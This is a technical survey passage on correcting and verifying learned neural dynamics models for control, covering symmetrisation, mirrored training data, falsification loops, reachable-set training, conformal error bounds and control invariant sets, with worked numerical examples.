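If the true system is symmetric under reflection through zero, we can correct the trained model without retraining it:

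f_s(x) = (f(x) − f(−x))/2.

For positive x, the two-slope network gives (0.9x + 0.8x)/2 = 0.85x, and the result for negative x is the same. In the offset model, the two constants cancel and leave 0.9x. Both results equal the true maps.

The symmetrised model is still a ReLU network. It combines the original network with a copy that computes f(−x) by flipping the signs of the first-layer weights, and a shared last layer takes half the difference between f(x) and f(−x). The pendulum model would grow from 12 hidden units to 24. By the earlier rule of thumb, the 50-step version would have about four times as many regions, so recomputing its sets should still take minutes on a laptop.

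The corrected model's backward reachable set for a symmetric target must be symmetric, even if the model is inaccurate. Repeating the symmetry test therefore only checks whether the code is correct. Checking the model's accuracy requires other evidence, such as the known equilibria or new measurements.

Symmetrising the model would remove the one-sided pendulum result. The symmetrised model satisfies f_s(0) = 0, so every backward set of the target would contain the resting state.

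If e(x) is the original error and the true system is symmetric, the new error is (e(x) − e(−x))/2. The correction removes the part of the error that is the same at x and −x and keeps the part that changes sign. For example, if the true system is 0.9x and the model is 0.95x, the correction leaves the model unchanged because its error, 0.05x, changes sign. The largest one-step error over a symmetric region cannot increase, but the error at an individual state can.

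In the toy model from the first section, the slope was correct at 0.5 for positive states and wrong at 0.6 for negative ones. Symmetrising gives 0.55 for both, which halves the error for negative states but introduces one for positive states. The five-step backward set changes from [−1.29, 3.2] to [−1.99, 1.99], while the true set is [−3.2, 3.2]. On the original test data, where only 5% of states were negative, the root-mean-square error rises from 0.013 to 0.029. When one side has much better data, it is better to keep the model on that side and use its mirror image on the other. The two halves must agree along the dividing line, or the model will be discontinuous there.

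Symmetrising can make a model worse if the real system is asymmetric. Suppose the true system maps x to 0.9x + 0.005 and the model is perfect. Symmetrising moves the equilibrium from 0.05 to 0 and changes the ten-step backward set from [−0.380, 0.193] to [−0.287, 0.287]. But if the model's constant is 0.02 instead, symmetrising reduces the error in the constant from 0.015 to 0.005. In this example, it helps whenever the real constant is less than half the model's.

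For a larger group of symmetries, the corrected model is the average of S^(−1) f(Sx) over every S in the group, which takes one copy of the network per symmetry.

### Mirrored data and symmetric networks

Mirrored training data include a transition from −x to −y for every recorded transition from x to y. The effect on training follows from writing f(x) as f_s(x) + s(x)/2. The mean squared error on the enlarged data set is then

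mean of |f_s(x) − y|² + mean of |s(x)/2|²,

with both means taken over the original recordings. Training on mirrored data therefore fits the symmetrised model to the recordings and penalises asymmetry at the same time. Unlike symmetrisation alone, it can also reduce errors that have opposite signs on the two sides. Training rarely brings the asymmetry exactly to zero, but symmetrising the finished network removes what remains and leaves the first term unchanged.

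Wang found that without rotated copies of the training data, an ordinary network's error at the worst unseen orientation was more than ten times its error at familiar ones. Training on copies from the whole rotation group reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

A network with the symmetry built in has a ratio of exactly 1. Wang's networks represent the state as a list of vectors, and each layer combines whole vectors using scalar weights. The nonlinear steps depend only on quantities that rotation does not change, such as the inner product of two vectors. Rotating the input therefore rotates the output, whatever the weights are, so training cannot break the symmetry. If the true system has the same symmetry, rotating the state also rotates the prediction error without changing its length. For the pendulum's reflection, training f_s from the start instead of f would have the same effect.

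Wang broke the errors down for PushT, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block. An error of 1 equals the error from predicting that nothing changes.

| Predicted quantity | Symmetric network, every orientation | Ordinary network, familiar orientations | Ordinary network, worst unseen orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc position | 0.00096 | 0.0018 | 0.089 |
| Block position | 0.563 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
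| Block rotation | 0.563 | 0.77 | 2.33 |

At unseen orientations, the ordinary network still predicted the disc's nearly linear motion fairly well, but its predictions for the block were worse than no prediction at all. The symmetric network's error for the block was large at every orientation, at 0.563. On recordings from a real robot arm, the two networks had errors of 0.004 and 0.003 at familiar orientations, so the symmetry made little difference there.

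Building a known symmetry into the model can also reduce the amount of data needed. In a synthetic task with test cases at all orientations, the symmetric network had an error of 0.210 after 32 transitions, while the ordinary network's error was still 0.233 after 512. *Adaptive Symmetry Discovery for Dynamical System Identification* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) proves that a known symmetry shortens the trajectory needed to identify a system exactly, assuming noise-free data and a system that is linear in a fixed set of features.

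In a polynomial model with two state variables and terms up to degree three, each equation has ten coefficients, so identifying them takes at least ten transitions. Symmetry under reflection through zero rules out the constant and the three quadratic terms, which leaves six coefficients. The same kind of restriction would have kept the false constants out of the regression model of the Lorenz system. Tahmasebi and Weber also show how to learn an unknown finite symmetry group from the trajectory, but a symmetry learned from the training data is not independent evidence about the model.

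Many systems are only partly symmetric. In *Latent Mixture of Symmetries for Sample-Efficient Dynamic Learning*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that assuming one symmetry for the whole system causes large errors when the relevant symmetry changes over time. Their model combines rotations, scalings and translations, and a small network sets the weight of each based on the current time and state. It outperformed existing methods at filling gaps in recordings and extending them. Such a model is harder to test with reachable sets because there is no single transformation that should leave its backward sets unchanged.

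Where there are no data, a partly wrong symmetry may still be better than none. When Wang gradually broke the rotational symmetry of the simulated world, the symmetric network's error at unseen orientations rose but stayed below the ordinary network's, even when the symmetry was more than 50% broken.

### New data where the model fails

New measurements are the only correction in the table that can show what the true system does in a region. The engineer should record transitions along the whole rollout, particularly in the highest-ranked regions, because the model may be accurate where the rollout starts.

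The new data also need enough weight in training. If 50 of 1,000 training states are negative, balancing the two sides requires adding 900 negative states or giving each of the 50 a weight of 19. Reweighting requires no new data, but it adds no information. Neither approach corrects measurement bias, such as that from a misaligned sensor.

FalConN, a program by Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, collects data where its model has just made a misleading prediction. Its purpose is to find inputs that make a real system break a safety requirement:

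1. Train a neural network to predict the unknown part of the system's rate of change, and add any known equations.
2. Approximate the trained network with a formula, which is easier to optimise.
3. Find the input for which the formula predicts the worst violation of the requirement.
4. Try that input on the true system. If the system violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise, add the new trajectory to the data and return to the first step.

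Kötz and colleagues retrain the network from scratch each time so that the earliest trajectories do not influence it too much. FalConN needed orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimisation methods that do not model the dynamics. This is evidence that model-guided experiments find violations efficiently, but it does not show that the final model is accurate. The search uses optimal control rather than reachable sets, so it may also miss errors that are irrelevant to the requirement.

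### Editing the weights

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) describes a method that uses exact reachable sets during training. In each pass through the data, the method computes all the inputs for which the network violates a safety property. It then selects representative examples, replaces each unsafe output with the nearest safe one, and trains the network on the corrected pairs.

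Replacing a dynamics model's output with the nearest permitted value may still leave it wrong. Suppose we know only that the true system keeps states that start between −0.1 and 0.1 inside that interval. The offset model sends 0.1 to 0.11, which is outside it. The nearest permitted value is 0.1, but the true next state is 0.09, so the repaired model would keep states in the interval but still be biased.

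A more limited repair changes only the last layer. The regions then stay the same, and every one-step prediction is linear in the weights being changed. If the predictions at a bounded region's corners lie in a permitted convex set, so do the predictions everywhere in the region. Finding the smallest change that meets these conditions at the corners is a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers handle well. Over several steps, the weights multiply one another, so the problem is no longer convex.

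Such edits have side effects, because each hidden unit affects the output in every region where it is on. They also usually cannot make a model symmetric. The network's output bends along each unit's boundary, and a symmetric model must bend in the corresponding way along the mirror image of that boundary. If no other unit has its boundary there, an edit can only restore symmetry by setting the first unit's output weights to zero. Symmetrisation avoids this by adding units with the mirrored boundaries.

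### Penalising large reachable sets

Shen and Chou include reachable sets in the training of their dynamics models. Their loss has two parts:

L = L_pred + λ L_reach.

L_pred is the squared prediction error over a rollout, with larger weights on later steps. To calculate L_reach, DiffReach starts from a small box around a recorded state and computes an outer set for each step. V is the sum of the widths of these sets over all steps and state variables, and L_reach is the average of log(1 + V). The number λ determines how much the widths matter.

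Early in training, the sets can become so large that the calculation is unstable. Shen and Chou therefore start with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the rollouts while shrinking the starting boxes to their intended size. They call the result certified training.

Shen and Chou tested certified training on a quadrotor and on a robot pushing a T-shaped object, with 1,000 random starting sets. It produced much smaller reachable sets than ordinary training and made the average predictions only slightly less accurate. For comparison, they ran the true dynamics from 64 states in each starting set and measured the box around the results. The certified models' reachable sets were much closer in volume to these boxes than the ordinarily trained models' sets were.

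Small sets can still be in the wrong place. Suppose the model is 0.9x + c and the starting set runs from m − ε to m + ε. After t steps, the set has

centre 0.9^t m + 10c(1 − 0.9^t) and width 2ε × 0.9^t.

The constant c moves the centre but does not appear in the width, so minimising L_reach does not change it directly. With ε = 0.1, the widths over ten steps add up to 1.17 whether c is 0 or 0.02, although c = 0.02 moves the final set by 0.13. In a network with several regions, an offset can affect the width indirectly by moving the set into a region with a different matrix. L_pred depends on c, but only where there are data.

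The penalty can even introduce a systematic error. Changing the slope from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the total width from 1.17 to 0.71, so L_reach favours a model with too much damping. When c is zero, this change widens the ten-step backward set of the usual target from ±0.287 to ±0.931, and no symmetry test would detect the error. L_pred pulls the slope back towards 0.9, so the final slope depends on λ. A bias of this kind could account for part of the slight loss of average accuracy that Shen and Chou report. They also plotted states from the certified sets with true trajectories, and the two overlapped closely, which is some evidence that the sets were in the right place.

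A penalty on the position of the forward sets would respond to the offset. In a symmetric model, the centres of the forward sets from a starting region and its mirror image add up to zero. In the offset model, they add up to 0.26 after ten steps. Training with DiffReach could penalise this sum, but Shen and Chou did not test such a penalty. The bounds would have to treat both sides alike, because loose bounds can make a symmetric model's sets lopsided.

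### Has anyone completed the loop?

Vincent and Schwager suggested retraining the model but did not do it. No published study seems to have used reachable sets to find a systematic error in a neural dynamics model, then retrained the model and recomputed the sets.

The closest work is *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024). A Koopman model describes a nonlinear system through a list of functions of its state, chosen so that the list changes approximately linearly from step to step. Bak and colleagues compute the model's reachable set and find the trajectory in it that comes closest to violating a requirement, or violates it most. They then run the true system from the same starting state with the same input. If the system meets the requirement, they retrain the model on the new data and repeat. On 16 of 19 benchmarks, this took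 fewer simulations than any tool in a 2022 competition.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a loop that uses reachable sets, measurements and retraining to find a fault in the system rather than in the model. The loop continues until the system violates the requirement. By then the model, which is linear rather than a neural network, may be accurate only near the trajectories that mattered for the search.

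*Safe-by-Repair* (2021) compares sets before and after a correction, but it corrects a controller rather than a dynamics model. The method uses convex optimisation to repair an unsafe network whose structure is a special lattice. A plot shows the safe starting states over 20 steps before and after the repair.

An experiment on the pendulum could test whether reachable sets help choose new training data. One group of models would receive new data from the regions that the backward set flags, and another would receive the same amount of data from random states. Both groups would need many training runs, because a single retrained network might improve by chance. The comparison should use the true pendulum's backward set as well as the symmetry measure, so that a symmetric but inaccurate model does not count as a success. The whole experiment would run on a laptop, since each model has 12 hidden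 units and the reachability calculations take a minute or two.

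## Safe control with a model known to be wrong

Retraining may not remove all of an error, and a system sometimes has to run before its model can be retrained. A controller proved safe on the model may be unsafe on the real system. In the earlier offset example, the true system is 0.9x and the model is 0.9x + 0.02. Suppose that both formulas already include the controller's actions and that states below 0.1 are forbidden. If the state starts at 0.2, the model keeps it there forever, so the exact reachable sets prove the controller safe from that start. In the true system, the state falls below 0.1 at the seventh step.

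### Adding the error to the model

To carry a proof over to the real system, the engineer can use the extended model from conformance testing, with w standing for the model's error:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), with w(t) in W.

Suppose W contains the error g(x, u) − f(x, u) for every state and control that can occur. If a reachable set of this extended model contains the true state at one step, some w in W corrects the model's error there, so the next set contains the next true state. The extended model's sets therefore contain the whole true trajectory. If they stay clear of a forbidden region, so does the real system. W usually comes from recordings, through conformant identification or a similar method, and the proof holds only if this W contains every error that can occur.

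In the example, W can range from −0.02 to 0.02. As before, the lower end of the predicted set is the true trajectory. It falls below 0.1 at the seventh step, so the false proof no longer holds.

To guarantee that the system reaches a target, the engineer shrinks the target by W and requires the model's predicted state to land in the smaller target. For the target from −0.1 to 0.1, the predicted state must land between −0.08 and 0.08, which it does from starting states between −0.111 and 0.067. The true system reaches the full target from any state between −0.111 and 0.111, so the guarantee is valid but leaves out a fifth of the starting states that work.

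Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, use this kind of shrinking to train a controller. They compute inner approximations of the backward sets along a planned trajectory and shrink each one by W. From any state in one set, some allowed control takes the model into the shrunken version of the next set, so the real system lands in the full set. They train a network to steer towards the centre of each shrunken set. The network may not always succeed, so they check it separately and obtain a statistical guarantee.

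Xu and colleagues assume that f and W are known. They also need f to be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU models because their slopes jump at region boundaries. But the shrinking step works for any model.

### The cost of treating a bias as noise

The table follows the start at 0.2 in the offset example.

| Steps | Model alone | Model with w within 0.02 | True system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.180 to 0.220 | 0.180 |
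| 7 | 0.2 | 0.096 to 0.304 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.024 to 0.376 | 0.024 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 |

Each step multiplies the width of the predicted set by 0.9 and adds 0.04, so the width settles at 0.04/(1 − 0.9) = 0.4. The final set contains the true equilibrium, 0, but the predicted sets never shrink to that single point.

This rules out many proofs that should succeed. If states above 0.3 were forbidden, the start at 0.2 would be safe, but the predicted set extends past 0.3 from the seventh step on. From that step on, the set is also wider than the target, which runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so the extended model cannot guarantee that the system is in the target, whatever state it starts from. The true system reaches the target by step 22 from every state between −1 and 1.

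Subtracting 0.02 from every prediction removes the need for w in this example. Most real systems also have some noise. If the noise stays within ±0.005, then without the correction a zero-centred W has to cover ±0.025, and the predicted set settles at a width of 0.5. With the correction, the width is 0.1.

Feedback can also shrink the final set without correcting the bias. A controller that changes the slope from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the set from [0, 0.4] to [0, 0.08]. If the slope is above 1, the set's width grows without limit. With a slope of 1.1, it reaches 0.64 after ten steps.

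### Verifying controllers trained on learned models

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a dynamics model from data and uses it to find a controller that earns a high reward. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, proposed a safety check for such controllers in the same year as Vincent and Schwager's pendulum experiment. It has four steps:

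1. Measure the model's prediction errors on held-out data and calculate their standard deviation σ for each state variable. W is the box that allows an error of up to 3σ in either direction.
2. Compute the forward reachable tube, which contains every state the extended model can be in at any time up to the horizon.
3. If the tube touches an obstacle, reject the controller for the full set of starting states.
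4. Compute the obstacle's backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which the extended model can hit the obstacle within the horizon. The starting states outside this tube are safe, so the controller can still run from there.

Gupta and Hwang compute the tubes by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They start with a function that is negative inside the obstacle and positive outside, and follow it backwards in time. At each state, they assume the most harmful error in W, which for each variable is either +3σ or −3σ, depending on which way the function slopes. The backward tube is the set of states where the result is zero or negative.

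This method works with any common activation function and allows sets of any shape. But the solver uses a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Gupta and Hwang cite earlier results with ten variables, which they consider enough for most physical systems.

The first test used a simulated robot moving in a plane with two obstacles. It covered three models, trained on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, with three controllers for each model. All nine forward tubes hit the same obstacle, and the tubes of the true dynamics confirmed that each controller was unsafe. The experiment therefore showed that the method can reject unsafe controllers, but it included no controller that was safe from every starting state. The safe starting states that the method found closely matched the results of sampled trajectories, with small errors for the two models trained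 on more data. In a second test, with a simulated aircraft in three dimensions, the method found fewer safe starting states than there were, which is an error in the safe direction.

The ±3σ box can fail for a biased model. The standard deviation measures how much errors vary around their average, so a constant error of 0.02 has a standard deviation of zero. The box would have zero width and would not contain the error. Using the root-mean-square error instead would give ±0.06, which contains the bias but treats it as noise of up to three times its size. Adding the average error to the model's predictions first would avoid both problems.

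In later work, *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu and Zhang (2024) train the controller to be verifiable instead of checking it only at the end. They start with a short horizon and lengthen it as training succeeds, reusing parts of earlier proofs. They also train several controllers for different groups of starting states, because a single controller that is safe from all of them can be hard to find. On five control problems, they proved safety under the neural network model over horizons up to ten times as long as existing methods could.

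Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, extend the guarantee to the true system, with a stated probability. They use conformal prediction, which turns the errors on past cases into a bound that should hold for a new case with a chosen probability. After training a model and a controller, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the controller on the true system from 1,000 random starts and measure how far the model's prediction is from the true state at each step.
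2. Choose an error bound for each step so that all the bounds should hold together on a new trajectory with probability at least 0.9.
3. Draw 2,000 new starting states, predict a trajectory from each, and widen every predicted state by its error bound. A start passes if none of the resulting sets touches an unsafe state.

If a share p of N starts passes, their theorem gives the following lower bound on the probability that a new trajectory is safe:

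(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α)(1 − δ).

Here α = 0.1 is the allowed failure rate of the error bounds, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky sample of starts. With N = 2,000, the result cannot exceed 83%, even if every start passes.

The theorem assumes that the guarantee holds from each starting state, but standard conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. All the failures may therefore lie in one region, as with the coverage guarantees for recordings. The bounds are also centred on the prediction, so they cover a bias in the same way as noise. For the offset model, they would give the same sets as in the table.

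Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others in seven simulated settings, the largest with 72 state variables. In the cart-and-pole task, none of the other methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while theirs guaranteed a high probability of safety at 50 steps. Some competing quadrotor controllers had equally long guarantees, but only because they had learned to keep the drone almost still. In several other settings, competing controllers earned more reward but were much less safe.

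### Control invariant sets

All these guarantees end at a fixed horizon. A control invariant set gives a guarantee with no time limit, because from every state in the set, some allowed control u keeps the next state in the set. With model error w, the definition is stricter because the controller has to choose u before it knows w. A set is robust control invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed u keeps the next state in the set for every w in W.

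Vincent and Schwager describe how to compute exactly, for a ReLU model, one step in building a robust control invariant set. For a given set of states, the program finds every allowed combination of state, control and disturbance whose next state lies outside the set. It then removes every state-control pair that appears in any of these combinations. The states with at least one control left form the predecessor set. Repeating this step from a small robust control invariant set produces larger ones, and the user can stop at any time with a valid result.

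For their example, they used an existing toolbox that starts with all allowed states and repeatedly removes those from which no control leads back into the remaining set. When no more states can be removed, the remaining set is control invariant. If the user stops earlier, the set may still contain states from which the system cannot be kept safe.

The example is a learned model of a pendulum with a motor. The true equation is

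angular acceleration = (u + mgl sin θ)/(ml²),

with a mass m of 1 kg, a length l of 1 m and the angle θ measured from upright. The motor's torque u is at most 5 newton-metres in either direction. Gravity's torque is 9.81 sin θ, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 31° of the upright or hanging position. Vincent and Schwager allowed angles up to 180° and velocities up to 180° per second in both directions, and did not let the pendulum pass through the hanging position.

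The model had 217 regions. The calculation converged after 61 iterations and 10 hours and produced a set of 958 polyhedra in three separate pieces. In the middle piece, the motor can stop the pendulum from falling all the way down. In each outer piece, the motor can keep the pendulum on one side of the hanging position but cannot swing it back up.

The limits on angle, velocity and torque are symmetric, so the half-turn from the symmetry test should swap the two outer pieces and map the middle piece onto itself. Vincent and Schwager interpret the two outer pieces similarly but do not report this check. The check would take at most 958 × 958, or about 920,000, intersections of polyhedra.

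In a smaller example of a mismatch, the true system is 1.2x + u, with u between −0.1 and 0.1, and the model has an extra constant of 0.02.

| Model | Largest control invariant set |
|---|---|
| True system | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Model with the offset | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| Model with the offset and w within 0.02 | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| Symmetrised model | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The offset model's safe set includes unsafe states on the left. From −0.55, even the strongest push to the right takes the true system to −0.56, and it then moves further left at every step. Adding w removes all such states but also excludes safe ones between 0.3 and 0.5. Symmetrising the model gives the correct set without w. The pendulum calculation did not include w, so its set guarantees safety only for the model.

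### Planning with reachable sets

A controller can calculate reachable sets while it runs instead of computing a safe set in advance. Model predictive control plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few, measures the state and plans again. Shen and Chou use DiffReach in this kind of control. Their planner samples many action sequences and, for each one, computes the predicted trajectory from the measured state and outer sets from a small box around that state. It adds a penalty to the sequence's cost if the sets enter a forbidden region or grow too large. It can then improve the best sequence by following the gradient of the sets.

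They tested the planner on a robot pushing a T-shaped block around a forbidden area and on a quadrotor avoiding a sphere. They compared three combinations:

- the new planner with models from certified training, which penalises large reachable sets
- an ordinary planner with the same models
- an ordinary planner with ordinary models

All three had similar success rates with small disturbances or none. With large disturbances, the first consistently succeeded more often, and the third did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. Shen and Chou plot these rates but don't give the exact numbers. They did not test the new planner with ordinary models, so it is unclear whether the planner would help as much without certified training.

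In one failure, the ordinary planner moved the pusher so close to the block that they touched by accident, and the robot could not recover. A reachable set around the planned position would have included the contact, even though the predicted trajectory did not.

The planner also ran on a real Kuka robot arm in the block-pushing task. It produced about ten plans per second, or five with the gradient step, which was fast enough for smooth motion. Shen and Chou describe this hardware test as qualitative.

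Shen and Chou state that their guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics". Their sets allow for uncertainty in the starting state but not for error in the model. For the offset model, suppose the planner starts at 0.2 and allows for an error of 0.05 in the measured state. The predicted set stays centred on 0.2 and shrinks, and the true state leaves it at the third step. Frequent replanning hides this problem because each new measurement puts the set back around the true state. That may explain good results in practice, but it does not guarantee that a whole plan is safe. Shen and Chou suggest adding error bounds from conformal prediction.

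The planner also enforces safety through a penalty rather than a strict constraint, so if every sampled sequence is unsafe, it still returns the one with the lowest cost. A system that relies on the guarantee has to check the final plan and have a fallback in case the check fails.

### Handling a region where the model is wrong

When a mismatch in the reachable sets reveals a region where the model is unreliable, the engineer can treat that region as an obstacle. W then has to be valid only outside the region, because the extended model's reachable sets never enter it. This works when the system can go around the region. A pendulum can't, since it has to pass through angles on both sides of its resting position to swing.

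Alternatively, the engineer can use a larger W only inside the region. Vincent and Schwager's definition of a robust control invariant set allows W to depend on the state and the control, and Ma and colleagues train a network to predict such a variable error bound while they train the controller. The benefit shows in the toy model from the first section, which is exact for positive states and has an error of up to 0.1 for negative states down to −1. From a start at 1, the predicted set after five steps runs from −0.178 to 0.225 if w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero in every state, but it is the single correct value, 0.031, if w is applied only to negative states. Choosing W is harder for states outside the training data, because there are no measurements to base it on. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) addresses planning in such states, again with conformal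 prediction.

The third option is to hand over to a backup controller before the system becomes unsafe, whenever the main controller's action could take the state outside a robust control invariant set. In the example with slope 1.2, this set runs from −0.5 to 0.3. If the state is 0.2 and the main controller asks for u = 0.05, the next state could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.33, so the system should reject the action. The largest control that is certain to keep the state in the set is 0.02, and the backup can use that or any lower control that also keeps the state in the set. The rejected action would have taken the true system to 0.29, which is inside the set, and a model without the offset would have allowed it.

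Gupta and Hwang object that many methods assume a safe backup policy that may not exist. Without one, restricting the starting states may be the only way to use the main controller safely.

A system with a backup controller can also compare each measured state with the model's prediction. If the sensor is working and the difference falls outside W, the set of errors the safety proof allows for, the proof no longer applies. The system should then switch immediately to a backup whose own safety proof does not depend on W.
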